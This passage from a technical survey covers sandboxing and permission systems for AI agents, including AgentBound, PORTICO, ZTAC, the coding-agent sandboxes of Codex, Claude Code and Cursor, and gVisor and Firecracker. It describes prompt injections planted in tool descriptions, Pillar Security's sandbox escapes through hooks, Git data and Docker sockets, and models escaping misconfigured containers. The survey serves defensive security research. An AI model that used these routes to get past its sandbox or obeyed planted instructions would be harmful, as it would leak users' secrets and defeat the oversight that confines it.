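The second entry lets the server read environment variables, which many programs use for their API keys. The manifest lists only the kind of access. The user approves the details when the agent starts the server. In this case, they are the address of the forecast service and the one variable that holds its key. If the agent requests a kind of access that isn't in the manifest, AgentBound does not run the server.

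AgentBound enforces these choices by running the unmodified server in a Docker container. The container holds only the approved directories and variables, and its firewall blocks all traffic except to the approved addresses. These limits also apply to native code, which LavaMoat's policies for JavaScript packages cannot restrict once a package is allowed to load it.

The container installs the server's package before its firewall closes the network, so a malicious installation script could still contact an attacker, although it would find few files to steal. The firewall also filters by IP address, which many unrelated websites can share, so allowing one site can allow others. For devices such as cameras and microphones, the container can only grant or refuse access as a whole.

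### What the accuracy figure measures

Few developers would write manifests for thousands of existing servers by hand, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them. GPT-5 mini reads a server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest, with a reason for each capability. It does this five times, and GPT-5 then compares the drafts with the code and merges them into one. The researchers generated manifests for 296 popular servers twice, using a different vocabulary each time, for about $99 in total.

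To check the generated manifests, two of the researchers wrote their own for 48 of the servers, 24 each. With 17 possible capabilities per server, this gave 816 yes-or-no answers. The generated manifests matched 787 of them, or 96.4%.

That figure makes the task look harder than it was, because most of the answers are "no". The 296 servers average fewer than three of the four most common capabilities each, and most of the others are rare. An empty manifest would therefore have scored roughly 80%. By the stricter measure of whole-manifest matches, the score was 28 of 48.

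In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a permission that the researcher had included. The server would then fail at some task, and its users would probably notice. The other six gave a server more access than the researcher thought it needed, which is more dangerous because nothing visibly goes wrong.

Bühler and colleagues also report 80.9% accuracy from a survey of developers. They sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers, and 71 never replied. Of the rest, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The 80.9% is the share of acceptances among the 21 who had decided. One developer pointed out that a server did not need to read files because it only used web services.

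Neither figure covers servers that are malicious from the start. Someone would have to review each such server's manifest for access it should not need, as with LavaMoat's generated policies.

### Attacks that a manifest stops

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped all the attacks by eight servers and some of those by a ninth. The researchers had written or checked every manifest themselves, so the results show how AgentBound performs when the manifest is correct.

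One of the eight was a map server that secretly replaced the address of Google's map service with an attacker's, but the firewall blocked the new address. Another server changed a tool's description after the user had come to trust it. The new description contained an instruction for the model to read a file containing API keys, but the server's container did not give the server access to that file.

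AgentBound did not stop the other five. One was a server for telling the time. Its description included an instruction to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer to the attacker. The model could make the transfer through a separate, legitimate wallet server, so neither server exceeded its permissions. Preventing the theft would require a rule about who may receive money. AgentBound also failed to stop an SQL injection, in which an attacker's text changes a database query, because the server needed database access to work.

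The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup time and less than one millisecond to each operation. Most users would find these delays hard to notice next to the time a model takes to reply.

### Different rules for each call

A fixed manifest cannot allow good uses of a permission while blocking bad ones. Suppose an agent copies a settings file into a new project and then publishes the project on GitHub. This is harmless if the file contains only debugging options, but if it contains an API key, the agent has made the key public. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that Claude 4.5 Haiku can make this mistake. A manifest would have to allow publishing in both cases or in neither.

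Researchers at Brown University developed a system that sets new rules for every call. It begins with an automated analysis of the tool's code, which lists every effect the tool could have, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. They call this list a *synopsis*. In their example, a tool described as writing a file also sends usage statistics to its developer, and the synopsis includes this undisclosed network traffic. A user working on secret code can have a rule that blocks the call.

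Misleading documentation might influence the language models that AgentBound's generator relies on. The Brown analysis doesn't use the documentation and always gives the same result for the same code, but it has to allow for anything a tool's code permits. If a tool writes to whatever path the model supplies, the analysis cannot determine whether that path will be inside the user's project, so a rule about the project's folder would always block the tool.

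The tool's developer can solve this by replacing the ordinary function for writing files with a sandboxed one, which takes the rules for the current call as an extra argument and writes only where they allow. A second analysis checks that the tool has no unprotected effects and that its code cannot change the rules before they reach the sandboxed function. The developer has to do this work, but the user does not have to trust that the developer did it properly.

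The analysis does not cover a remote server that secretly runs different code. A complete system would therefore also need *remote attestation*, in which the server's hardware proves which program the server is running.

Adam and colleagues tested their prototype on three tasks, each in a harmless and a harmful version. It made the right decision in all six cases. The analysis without sandboxed functions was right in five. A fixed sandbox around the whole server was right in three, the same number as no protection. The fixed sandbox blocked a change the user had requested to their shell settings, and it let the API key reach GitHub.

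These tests assumed that the correct rules for each call already existed. Deciding that a settings file contains a secret, and that the next call must not publish it, may be the harder problem. The prototype also supports only tools written in Rust. Bühler and colleagues cite a survey in which 93.3% of MCP servers were written in JavaScript or Python. This kind of analysis is less precise in those languages and would block more legitimate calls.

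### Permissions that expire

An agent may need a file for ten minutes of a two-hour task, yet most systems leave the file available until the end. Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this *Lingering Authority* in a preprint of that name and describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws such permissions earlier.

In the main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to `api.py` and make a matching change in `serialization.py`. A *contract*, written before the task starts, lists the files the agent has at the beginning, the files it may ask for and the events that end each permission. The work then proceeds as follows:

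1. The agent starts with `api.py` and its tests.
2. It asks for `serialization.py`. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a *handle*, an identifier that works only for this file, this kind of use and this period.
3. The agent edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handle, removes it from the options it shows the model and rejects any later attempt to use it.

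PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores any claim by the model that they have passed or that it needs more time. The agent needs a new grant to regain access to the file, and that grant depends on another trusted event, such as a person's approval. Cancelling a handle has the same effect as switching off the forwarding object in Miller's construction for revocation. Cancellation does not erase what the model has already read, so an agent could still send the file's contents through another tool.

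Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused all ten times, and the other version allowed it every time. The results were the same in six further cases where the agent tried to write through an old handle, and in tests involving Git and network traffic.

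The split is expected, since the second version could not withdraw permissions. The tests confirm that PORTICO works as designed, but they do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

The loss in task completion is less predictable. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. When it could not request more files, it succeeded 21% of the time. On 14 tasks from real Python projects, the agent completed everything in the main test, both with PORTICO and with a version that did not withdraw permissions. In a supplementary test with other models, 31 of 42 runs were completed with PORTICO and all 42 with the other version. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to renew it, and some models did not request a renewal.

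### Hiding a tool and blocking a call

PORTICO removes an expired handle from the model's options, which affects what the model plans to do. As a separate protection, it rejects the call if the model tries to use the handle anyway.

AgentWarden, which Sidik and Rokach (2026) present in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, focuses more on hiding tools from the model. It works with the personal agent OpenClaw, which normally tells the model about at least 15 tools, including one for running shell commands, even if the user only wants a summary. AgentWarden sorts each session into one of six types based on the user's first message, then rewrites the model's instructions to mention only the tools suited to that type. A summarising session gets four tools, all for reading or searching. AgentWarden learns these lists from records of earlier sessions.

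Hiding a tool from the model gives only partial protection. Sidik and Rokach argue that "an agent cannot misuse a tool it does not know exists", but the model can read the tool's name on an attacker's web page and call it if the harness still accepts the call. AgentWarden therefore also adds the hidden tools to OpenClaw's list of forbidden tools, and a separate program removes dangerous calls from the model's replies before they reach OpenClaw. In a test of 500 tasks, this program blocked all 70 attempts to run shell commands, but also about 22 harmless attempts to write files.

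An experiment by Santos-Grueiro gives some idea of what hiding actions from a model adds to blocking them. One version of PORTICO showed the model a broad range of actions, while the other showed only the current ones. Both applied the same checks when the model acted, and neither carried out a forbidden action. Over 20 runs, the model made 84 forbidden attempts with the broad list and 67 with the narrow one. But in a smaller set of eight runs, it made 39 with the broad list and 48 with the narrow one. In these tests, blocking kept forbidden actions from being carried out, though hiding may save some wasted steps.

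Sidik and Rokach's main measure is the share of available tools that the agent uses. AgentWarden raised this from 7.8% to 22.7% in a test of 100 tasks. The share rose because the average number of available tools fell from 13 to 4.5, while the agent still made about one call per task. A shorter list gives an attacker fewer tools to misuse, but the measure does not count attacks.

AgentWarden made little difference on the AgentDojo benchmark, where attacks succeeded in 88.9% of cases with it and 90.3% without it. The benchmark's prompt injections misuse tools that the task needs, so removing the other tools does not help. CaMeL stopped almost every attack on the same benchmark, though with different models. Sidik and Rokach's paper is a preprint submitted to a workshop.

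### Deciding on the file instead of its name

All these systems must identify what each permission covers, and for files they usually do this by name. Names are unreliable because several can lead to the same file. If a rule protects `.env`, where many projects keep their passwords, an agent might reach it through a link called `config.txt`. It might also ask to read a harmless file, then replace that file with a link to `.env` after the check. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, attributes many of the recent attacks on coding agents to this gap between the name a program checks and the object it later uses.

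Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs the agent in a *cell*, a sandbox from which it cannot read the project, use the network or start other programs. The agent can only send requests to a trusted program called the *broker*. If the agent asks for `config.txt`, which is a link to `.env`, the broker follows the link and applies the rule for `.env`. It also records the file system's ID number for `.env`. To read the file, the broker opens each directory on the path in turn, refuses any link it meets, and checks that the file it reaches has the recorded number. Monty opens files in shared directories in a similar way.

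Some requests need a person's approval, which the broker ties to both the request and the file. Commey added the tie to the file after finding that, in an earlier version, an agent could get approval to read a test certificate through a link, then point the link at `.env` and reuse the approval. This kind of mistake is easy to make even when a designer is looking for it. Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC during development, and in seven of them a check on a name failed to cover the object behind it.

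Programs that the broker starts, such as Git and Python, run in a second sandbox with rules generated from the same policy. These programs have no network access and cannot start other programs. Python code can still use `eval`, because the same limits apply however the code was produced.

Commey tested several designs against 74 scripted attacks and a set of ordinary programming tasks:

| Design | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Attacks held for review | Single operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
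|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of tools | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

Both attacks that beat ZTAC sent a secret to a website that the policy allowed. The broker searches outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but one attack encoded the key and the other sent it in two halves. Ten of the 74 attacks reproduced publicly reported incidents. ZTAC blocked seven of these and held the other three for a reviewer.

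The way the tests handled approval makes the results look somewhat better than they would be in practice. In the attack tests, nobody approved the 14 requests that ZTAC held. In the tests of ordinary work, a simulated reviewer approved every request it received, which happened eight times in 46 operations. A real reviewer would have to tell the two kinds of request apart and would sometimes get it wrong.

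Commey's paper is also a preprint, and its author built the defence, the attacks and the imitation of existing sandboxes. The tests used one small Python project. Scripts issued the harmful requests in place of an AI agent, so a model refusing the attacker's instructions could not have improved the results.

### What the lost workflows needed

A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds to pass through the broker. The broker spends most of that time saving the request's identifier to disk so that nobody can send the same request twice. Starting a program takes 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than usual. Users would notice these delays much less than the three workflows that failed because ZTAC had removed something each one needed.

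One workflow built software with a Python script that started another program. Many build tools do this, but ZTAC forbids it because the second program could keep running after the script finished and replace a directory with a link while the broker was handling a later request.

Another workflow created a *virtual environment*, a folder with its own copy of Python and its own packages. Python developers routinely make one for each project. ZTAC protects the files that define the folder because a code editor may later run the Python program inside it without a sandbox. If the agent writes one of these files directly, the broker can ask a reviewer. A program that the agent started cannot request a review, so its attempt fails. The same limit caused one of the three single-operation failures, in which a Python script tried to read its settings from `.env`.

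The third workflow edited a file and saved the change with `git commit -a`. This command includes whatever the project's tracked files contain when it runs, so the agent could change them after the reviewer had approved the commit. ZTAC accepts a commit only if the agent has first selected the changes with `git add`, and it cancels the approval if the selection changes. An agent can easily learn to run `git add` first, so ZTAC blocks only the usual form of this workflow.

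Seven workflows are too few to estimate how much everyday programming ZTAC would prevent, but they show which removals prevent a lot of it. The ban on starting programs seems to prevent the most work relative to the protection it adds. When Commey lifted only that ban, no additional attacks out of the 74 succeeded, because the broker's careful way of opening directories also stops the replacement trick. When Commey removed both protections, one more attack succeeded. The ban is still useful because the broker checks and replaces a file in two separate steps when writing, and Commey's repeated trials did not test an attack between them.

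The build might work under a narrower rule that let a program start others only if ZTAC could guarantee that all of them stopped when the request ended. Commey notes that Linux can provide this guarantee with *control groups*, which manage a set of processes together, but the prototype runs only on macOS. Moving it to Linux would create another problem, because Landlock, one of the Linux features that NatiSand uses, grants access to whole directories and cannot exclude a single file inside one, such as `.env`.

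## Coding agents: confined processes and trusted programs outside them

ZTAC could not run a build script because it forbids one program from starting another. A coding agent could hardly work under that rule, since it repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. Every test run executes newly written code, so the agent's developers cannot remove dynamic code generation. Instead, they mainly remove the ability to write outside the project, use the network and make certain system calls.

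These limits restrict the agent's own commands fairly well. But a developer's computer also runs editors, Git and other tools that have full access and read the files the agent writes.

### What the agent loses

OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Cursor can run an agent's shell commands in a sandbox on the developer's own computer. These commands can change almost anything in the project folder, called the *workspace*. The table summarises the default settings described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's documentation, and Cursor's *Run Modes* and *sandbox.json reference*.

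| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | on | off until the user enables it | on in the recommended mode |
| Where commands can write | workspace and temporary folders | workspace and a temporary folder | workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | off | no websites until someone approves them | a built-in list of websites |
| Protected files in the workspace | all of `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | agent and editor settings, skills, Git hooks and configuration | editor settings, most agent settings, Git hooks and configuration |

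Reading is much less restricted. In Claude Code and Cursor, a sandboxed command can by default read most of the computer, including many files that hold passwords, so protecting secrets depends heavily on the network limit. Since October 2026, Cursor has also had a setting that makes the agent ask before it reads outside the workspace. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real key, then insert the key into requests to approved sites, much like Cloudflare's credential injection.

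Cursor's built-in allowlist has nearly 100 entries, most of them for downloading packages. It includes github.com, where an attacker can have an account. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad site can give a hijacked agent somewhere to send stolen data.

The cloud version of Codex reduces permissions partway through a job. The setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, disconnects the network before the agent starts.

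All three agents have ways to run commands outside the sandbox when those commands need more access. A person usually approves these, but Cursor's recommended mode and one of Claude Code's modes give the decision to a second model. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tool, local tool servers and *hooks* (commands that run automatically at certain moments) run outside it.

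### How the operating system enforces the limits

A harness can inspect a command such as `npm test` before running it, but the command may start a script that starts other programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* argues that checks in the harness are insufficient because the harness loses control once another process takes over. The operating system can apply the same limits to that process and everything it starts. As in ZTAC, these limits also cover code created with `eval`.

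On macOS, all three agents use Seatbelt, which runs a command under a written profile. This simplified profile lets a command read any file but write only in a project called `shop`.

```scheme
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process*)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop/.git/hooks"))
```

The second line blocks everything that later lines don't allow, including network access. The last line protects Git's hooks because later rules override earlier ones. Real profiles are longer because ordinary programs depend on many other macOS services.

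Apple deprecated Seatbelt's command-line tool in 2016, but Chrome still relies on Seatbelt. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor chose it despite the deprecation. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, containers can run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

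Linux offers several smaller mechanisms that developers have to combine. Landlock restricts access to files and seccomp filters system calls; NatiSand also uses both. *Bubblewrap* starts a program with its own view of the file system. It can show the whole disk as read-only, add the workspace as a writable folder, and then make `.git` inside the workspace read-only. It can also start the program without a network connection. Claude Code does this and sends permitted traffic through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each site.

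Landlock alone cannot make that exception for `.git`, just as it could not exclude `.env` for ZTAC. This may be why Codex changed its design. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a version that used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default. Cursor still prefers Landlock, and makes exceptions by covering each file the user has hidden from the agent with a copy that commands cannot read or change. According to Haugland, finding and covering these files is the slowest part of starting the Linux sandbox.

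Cursor uses seccomp to block system calls that its developers consider unsafe, and Codex uses it to restrict network access. Claude Code can optionally use it to block *Unix sockets*, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. All these mechanisms rely on the kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat any of them.

Windows has no close equivalent. OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex, while Cursor runs its Linux sandbox in Microsoft's Linux subsystem. Claude Code can also use that subsystem, but when it runs directly on Windows, it executes commands without a sandbox.

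### Fewer prompts

Vendors promote these sandboxes partly as a way to avoid frequent approval requests, which can also trouble CaMeL's users. If the operating system limits what a command can do, the agent can run most commands without asking for approval.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Haugland says sandboxed Cursor agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither company explains how it measured this, and the two figures are hard to compare because the products already asked for approval at different points. Both figures measure interruptions rather than attacks prevented. The reduction is still a benefit if developers read the remaining prompts more carefully, but neither company reports whether they do.

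In Cursor's tests, agents often repeated a blocked command without asking for the permission it needed. They recovered much better after Cursor began naming the restriction in the error message and sometimes suggesting that the agent ask for more access.

Some ordinary work still fails in Claude Code's sandbox. Docker does not run at all, and most database drivers can't reach even an approved site because they don't use the proxy. `git merge` fails if it has to replace a protected file. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. Anthropic gives the example of `docker compose`, which follows instructions in a project file. If a user exempts it, the agent can write instructions to that file from inside the sandbox, then run `docker compose` to execute them outside it.

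### Seven ways across the boundary

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) show in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that the same thing can happen without any exemption. Their employer, Pillar Security, tested Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity for several months and published seven findings in July 2026.

| Product | What the agent could use or change | What went wrong outside | Vendor's response |
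|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | the Python program in a virtual environment | the editor's Python extension ran it | fixed |
| Cursor | Git data in a folder not called `.git` | the editor's Git extension followed its settings | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | a settings file for hooks | Cursor ran the hooks | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | a settings file for editor tasks | the editor ran a task | Google gave it a lower rating |
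| Antigravity | macOS features missing from a blocklist | macOS ran code outside the sandbox | Google gave it a lower rating |
| Codex | the options of a Git command | Codex treated the command as safe | fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | the service acted for the agent | different for each product |

Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. Four of the seven findings fit this description exactly: the virtual environment, the Git data and the two settings files. The other three fit it only loosely: a request to a service, a command that Codex misjudged and a gap in the sandbox profile.

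Pillar sells software that monitors developers' computers for these handoffs between an agent and other programs, so it benefits if customers conclude that sandboxes are not enough. But its findings have outside support, since Cursor published advisories for several of them and OpenAI paid for two reports.

### Settings that run programs

Developers have long used project files to specify how to build, test and start a program. These files often contain commands, and editors run some of them automatically. That was reasonable when one colleague wrote the file and another reviewed it, but now a coding agent may write the file just after reading an attacker's instructions in a README.

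The hook flaw involved hooks written for Claude Code, which Cursor can read. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, Cursor versions before 3.0.0 ran these hooks without separate approval when the agent finished its turn. The agent could write the hooks' settings file because that file was in the workspace. Cursor's list of protected files now includes `.claude` settings and the whole `.vscode` folder, where editor tasks are stored.

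A list of names can be incomplete, as Cursor had already found with Git. In February 2026, a public record from GCVE (2026) described an escape through Git hooks. According to SentinelOne, Cursor 2.5 fixed it by blocking sandboxed writes to `.git` configuration. Pillar then found that the rule did not cover Git data kept in a folder with a different name. Commey described the same gap between a name and the object it refers to.

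Other vendors now protect some Git files and folders besides `.git` itself. If `.git` is a file that points to another folder, Codex protects that folder too. Claude Code protects the files that would turn the workspace itself into Git's data folder, and on Linux it deletes some of them if they appear while a command is running.

### A blocklist and a safe command

Antigravity's sandbox profile allowed everything except what it listed. macOS has many services that can start programs, and the list missed some of them. The other three products' profiles refuse everything by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised in 1975. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, agrees that this default closed the route he had used in Antigravity.

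Codex had a similar flaw in how it approved commands. It let commands on a list it treated as safe run without approval, including `git show`, which normally just displays an earlier change. But Codex checked only the command's name, and Git commands accept options that can make them write files or start other programs. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and paid a bounty. In Codex's strictest approval mode, Git commands with such options now need permission.

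### Three answers about Docker

Docker starts containers through a background service with much more access than an agent's sandbox allows. If an agent can contact the service, it can request a container that can open the user's files. The sandbox doesn't block this because the service, not the agent, opens the files. In Lisichkin's tests, this worked only if the user had already turned on network access.

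Lisichkin's detailed account shows that only Cursor changed its product, although Pillar's summary and Techzine both report the problem as fixed. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity. Google's Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because the behaviour depended on the user's settings. It argued that Codex blocks Unix sockets, including Docker's, unless the user allows them.

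OpenAI's current documentation supports this only in part. The rule about sockets belongs to a network proxy that is off by default. If a user turns on network access but not the proxy, commands get what OpenAI calls "unrestricted direct outbound access". Anyone who enables the network in Codex should probably enable the proxy as well.

### Google's lower rating

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity ratings because an attacker would first have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a repository containing planted instructions. According to The Next Web, Google did not patch either flaw.

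The condition makes an attack less likely, but developers open strangers' repositories all the time, and Pillar argues that this is the everyday risk of coding agents. The flaws in Cursor also required the agent to follow an attacker's instructions, and Cursor fixed them. Google's reasoning might justify giving its own flaws lower priority, but it is a weak reason to leave them unfixed, especially since a closed sandbox profile was already standard in competing products, including Google's own Gemini CLI.

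### NVIDIA's rules

NVIDIA's security team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- no network connections except to known, trusted destinations
- no writing outside the workspace
- no writing to configuration files, wherever they are

The third goes further than most vendors' defaults. NVIDIA wants it to cover hooks, skills, tool-server settings and the instruction files that agents read at startup. The agent should not be able to change these even if the user approves, so a developer would have to edit them by hand. NVIDIA's other recommendations include running the whole editor and everything it starts in a sandbox, keeping secrets away from the agent, and asking for approval every time an action breaks a rule, instead of letting one approval cover later uses.

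NVIDIA's guidance was not a response to Pillar's findings, but the findings are a useful test of it.

| Failure | Control that would have helped | Work it would prevent or slow down |
|---|---|---|
| hook and task settings | no writing to configuration files | setting up builds, debuggers and hooks for the user |
| Git data under another name | the same, if it recognises the files | creating repositories, and some merges |
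| Python in a virtual environment | a sandbox around the whole editor | extensions that need other files or services |
| gaps in a blocklist | refusing everything not listed | opening browsers and other applications |
| Docker | network limits that cover local sockets | building containers and testing against databases in them |
| a Git command with unsafe options | operating-system limits on approved commands too | very little |

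The rule against writing configuration would have stopped both settings-file attacks. It would also have stopped the Git attack, provided the sandbox recognised Git's files under an unfamiliar name. It probably would not have stopped the virtual environment attack, because the agent changed a program rather than a configuration file. An operator could protect virtual environment files as well, but when ZTAC did so, it could no longer create virtual environments.

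The second mandatory control would have done little against the four file-based attacks, since the agent wrote inside the workspace. It is still necessary because, without it, an agent could change the user's shell startup file, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

Network limits might have prevented the Docker attack, but only if they covered connections within the computer, which a list of approved websites may not do. On macOS, Seatbelt treats a connection to Docker's socket as network use, so a profile can block it. But this also stops sandboxed tests from starting a database in a container. Developers who rely on such tests may exempt Docker from the sandbox, which restores much of the original problem.

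### How far to extend the ban

No vendor's defaults fully meet NVIDIA's third rule. Cursor lets agents write to its folders for rules, commands and skills, although NVIDIA warns that such files can steer an agent later or contain scripts. Cursor probably left these folders open on purpose, because developers ask agents to write these files. Claude Code protects its skills and settings from sandboxed commands, but the user can approve rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox. Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, which protects hooks but should also stop an agent from committing its work from inside the sandbox.

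Pillar Security objects to any list of protected files, because the next release of an editor may add another file that starts a program. A list of the few files an agent may write would be safer, but Pillar expects it to break real work within the first week. It would also place no limits on the programs that later read those files.

Ordinary source code sets a further limit, because the agent's job is to change it and the developer will eventually run the result. Anthropic warns that an agent can modify the code in any project folder its sandbox lets it write to. A test file can do as much harm as a hook if the developer runs it outside the sandbox. The developer at least has a chance to read the test first, whereas an editor may run a hook without anyone noticing. NVIDIA's rule is therefore most valuable for files that other programs run automatically.

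If the program that reads a file runs under the same limits as the program that wrote it, there is no need to list every dangerous file. Had Cursor's Python extension run in the agent's sandbox, the altered Python program would have given the agent no additional access. This is why NVIDIA recommends a sandbox for the whole editor, and Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the agent's policy where possible. Confining the whole editor is harder than confining shell commands, because an editor and its extensions also sign in to websites, connect to databases and start Docker.

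Claude Code users can put the whole agent, including its hooks and tool servers, in a container or virtual machine. If they then open the same project in an editor on the host, that editor can still run what the agent wrote.

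## Containers, virtual machines and closed networks

Containers and virtual machines confine everything an agent runs, in any language. A program inside one can call `eval`, start other programs and load compiled packages such as NumPy, which a small interpreter like Monty cannot run. The operator limits the program by controlling what it can request from the operating system and which computers it can contact.

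The main designs differ in how much of the host's software a hijacked program can attack directly. A container shares the host's kernel. Google's gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on virtual hardware. With each design, the operator still has to decide which files and services to share.

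### Containers share the host's kernel

Suppose an agent has written a program that analyses a folder of sales figures. This command runs it in a Docker container.

```sh
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  -v "$PWD/sales:/sales:ro" python:3.13 python /sales/report.py
```

The program has access to a small Linux system with Python and one folder from the host, which it can read but not change. It has no network connection. If an attacker has hijacked the model, the program can read every sales figure and report false totals, but the user's other files do not appear in its file system.

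Docker builds this restricted view from features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give a process its own set of files, processes and network connections. Control groups limit its memory and processor time, and seccomp filters its system calls. The calls that seccomp permits still go directly to the host's kernel, which also protects everything else on the machine, so a single flaw in how the kernel handles one of those calls can let the process escape.

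Blocking more system calls would help, but ordinary software needs many of them. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that a trivial Linux program needs at least 15 different calls, and cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224. Operators therefore have to trade security against compatibility, as they do when they remove functions from a language.

An attacker may not need a kernel flaw if the operator has made a mistake, such as giving the container access to Docker's background service. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that leading models reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes. Their benchmark predates the strongest current models, but a later revision of the paper reports that Claude Mythos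 Preview saturates it.

Containers have little overhead because they don't need a second kernel. Agache and colleagues say they start in milliseconds, though Docker took considerably longer in Pydantic's comparison. Much open-source agent software relies on plain Docker, according to Marchand and colleagues, while the largest cloud providers typically use gVisor or small virtual machines.

### gVisor's second kernel

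An operator who has installed gVisor can use it for the sales report by adding `--runtime=runsc` to the Docker command. The program's system calls then go to a component called the *Sentry*, which carries them out with its own code. gVisor's developers call it an application kernel, because it does a kernel's work for the program but runs as an ordinary process on the host. When the program opens a sales file, the Sentry gets the file from a separate process that manages the container's file system. gVisor's *Security Model* states that no system call passes straight through to the host.

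The Sentry has to make some system calls, so gVisor restricts it too. It can use files that another process has opened for it, but except in certain configurations it cannot open files or create network sockets on the host. An attacker who takes over the Sentry would normally need another flaw to reach the host. gVisor (2019) gives the aim as "no single vulnerability should compromise the host".

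The developers wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. They keep any code that bypasses Go's protections in separately named files so that reviewers can find it. Code that bypassed similar protections in Rust contributed to the escape from Monty.

A program in gVisor can read and write the container's files and use its network connection much as it could under plain Docker, because the second kernel does not change what the operator has shared. According to the project's description on pkg.go.dev, gVisor is not a tool for limiting a service's access, and operators should be careful about what data they give a container.

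gVisor's cost falls mostly on programs that make many system calls, because each call takes a longer route. Programs that need specialised Linux features may also fail, since the Sentry implements only the common ones. It leaves many operations to the host, which saves memory but can make them slower. In gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, the project advertises "instant cold starts" and lower idle memory than small virtual machines. These are promotional claims, and they are harder to weigh than Firecracker's published measurements.

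### Small virtual machines

A program in a virtual machine makes its system calls to a *guest kernel* that serves only that machine. The host treats the guest kernel as untrusted, so a hijacked program that takes full control of it still has only the files, memory and network access that the operator gave the machine.

Amazon built Firecracker to run *microVMs*, small virtual machines for services such as Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand. Lambda accepts any Linux program, so Amazon could not use V8 isolates, which Cloudflare uses.

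Firecracker's developers made it small by leaving out most of the virtual hardware. QEMU, a widely used alternative, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and supports over 40 kinds of device. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, including automated tests, and offers little more than a disk, a network connection and a simple console. Leaving out hardware also removes capabilities, but it affects few programs. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed in a microVM, apart from software that needed particular hardware.

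To escape, an attacker has to find a flaw in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Amazon runs Firecracker in a sandbox called the *jailer*, which hides the host's files, permits only 24 system calls and limits their arguments. The jailer should contain an attacker who takes over Firecracker, but it would probably do little against a flaw in KVM, because KVM is inside the host's kernel.

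Agache and colleagues argue that this boundary is easier to defend than a full kernel's system calls, since it consists of hardware support and a fairly simple program. gVisor's developers object that virtualisation does not by itself make a system safer, because the host's code for virtual devices can be more complex than a system call. Both groups are defending their own designs. Either design exposes much less to an attacker than an ordinary container does, and the better choice may depend on which programs the agent has to run.

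Neither gVisor nor Firecracker fully prevents timing attacks such as Spectre. gVisor relies on the host's protections. Amazon recommends several measures for Firecracker, including turning off the processor feature that lets two programs share a core at the same time.

In tests by Agache and colleagues, Firecracker started Linux in roughly 125 to 150 milliseconds. It used about 3 megabytes of memory per virtual machine on top of the memory allocated to that machine, while QEMU used 131. These figures exclude the guest kernel's memory, which comes out of the virtual machine's own allocation.

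These 2020 figures come from Firecracker's developers, who used a stripped-down kernel without a network connection. A connection added about 20 milliseconds, and Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900. An operator who uses an ordinary Linux image could therefore lose most of Firecracker's startup speed.

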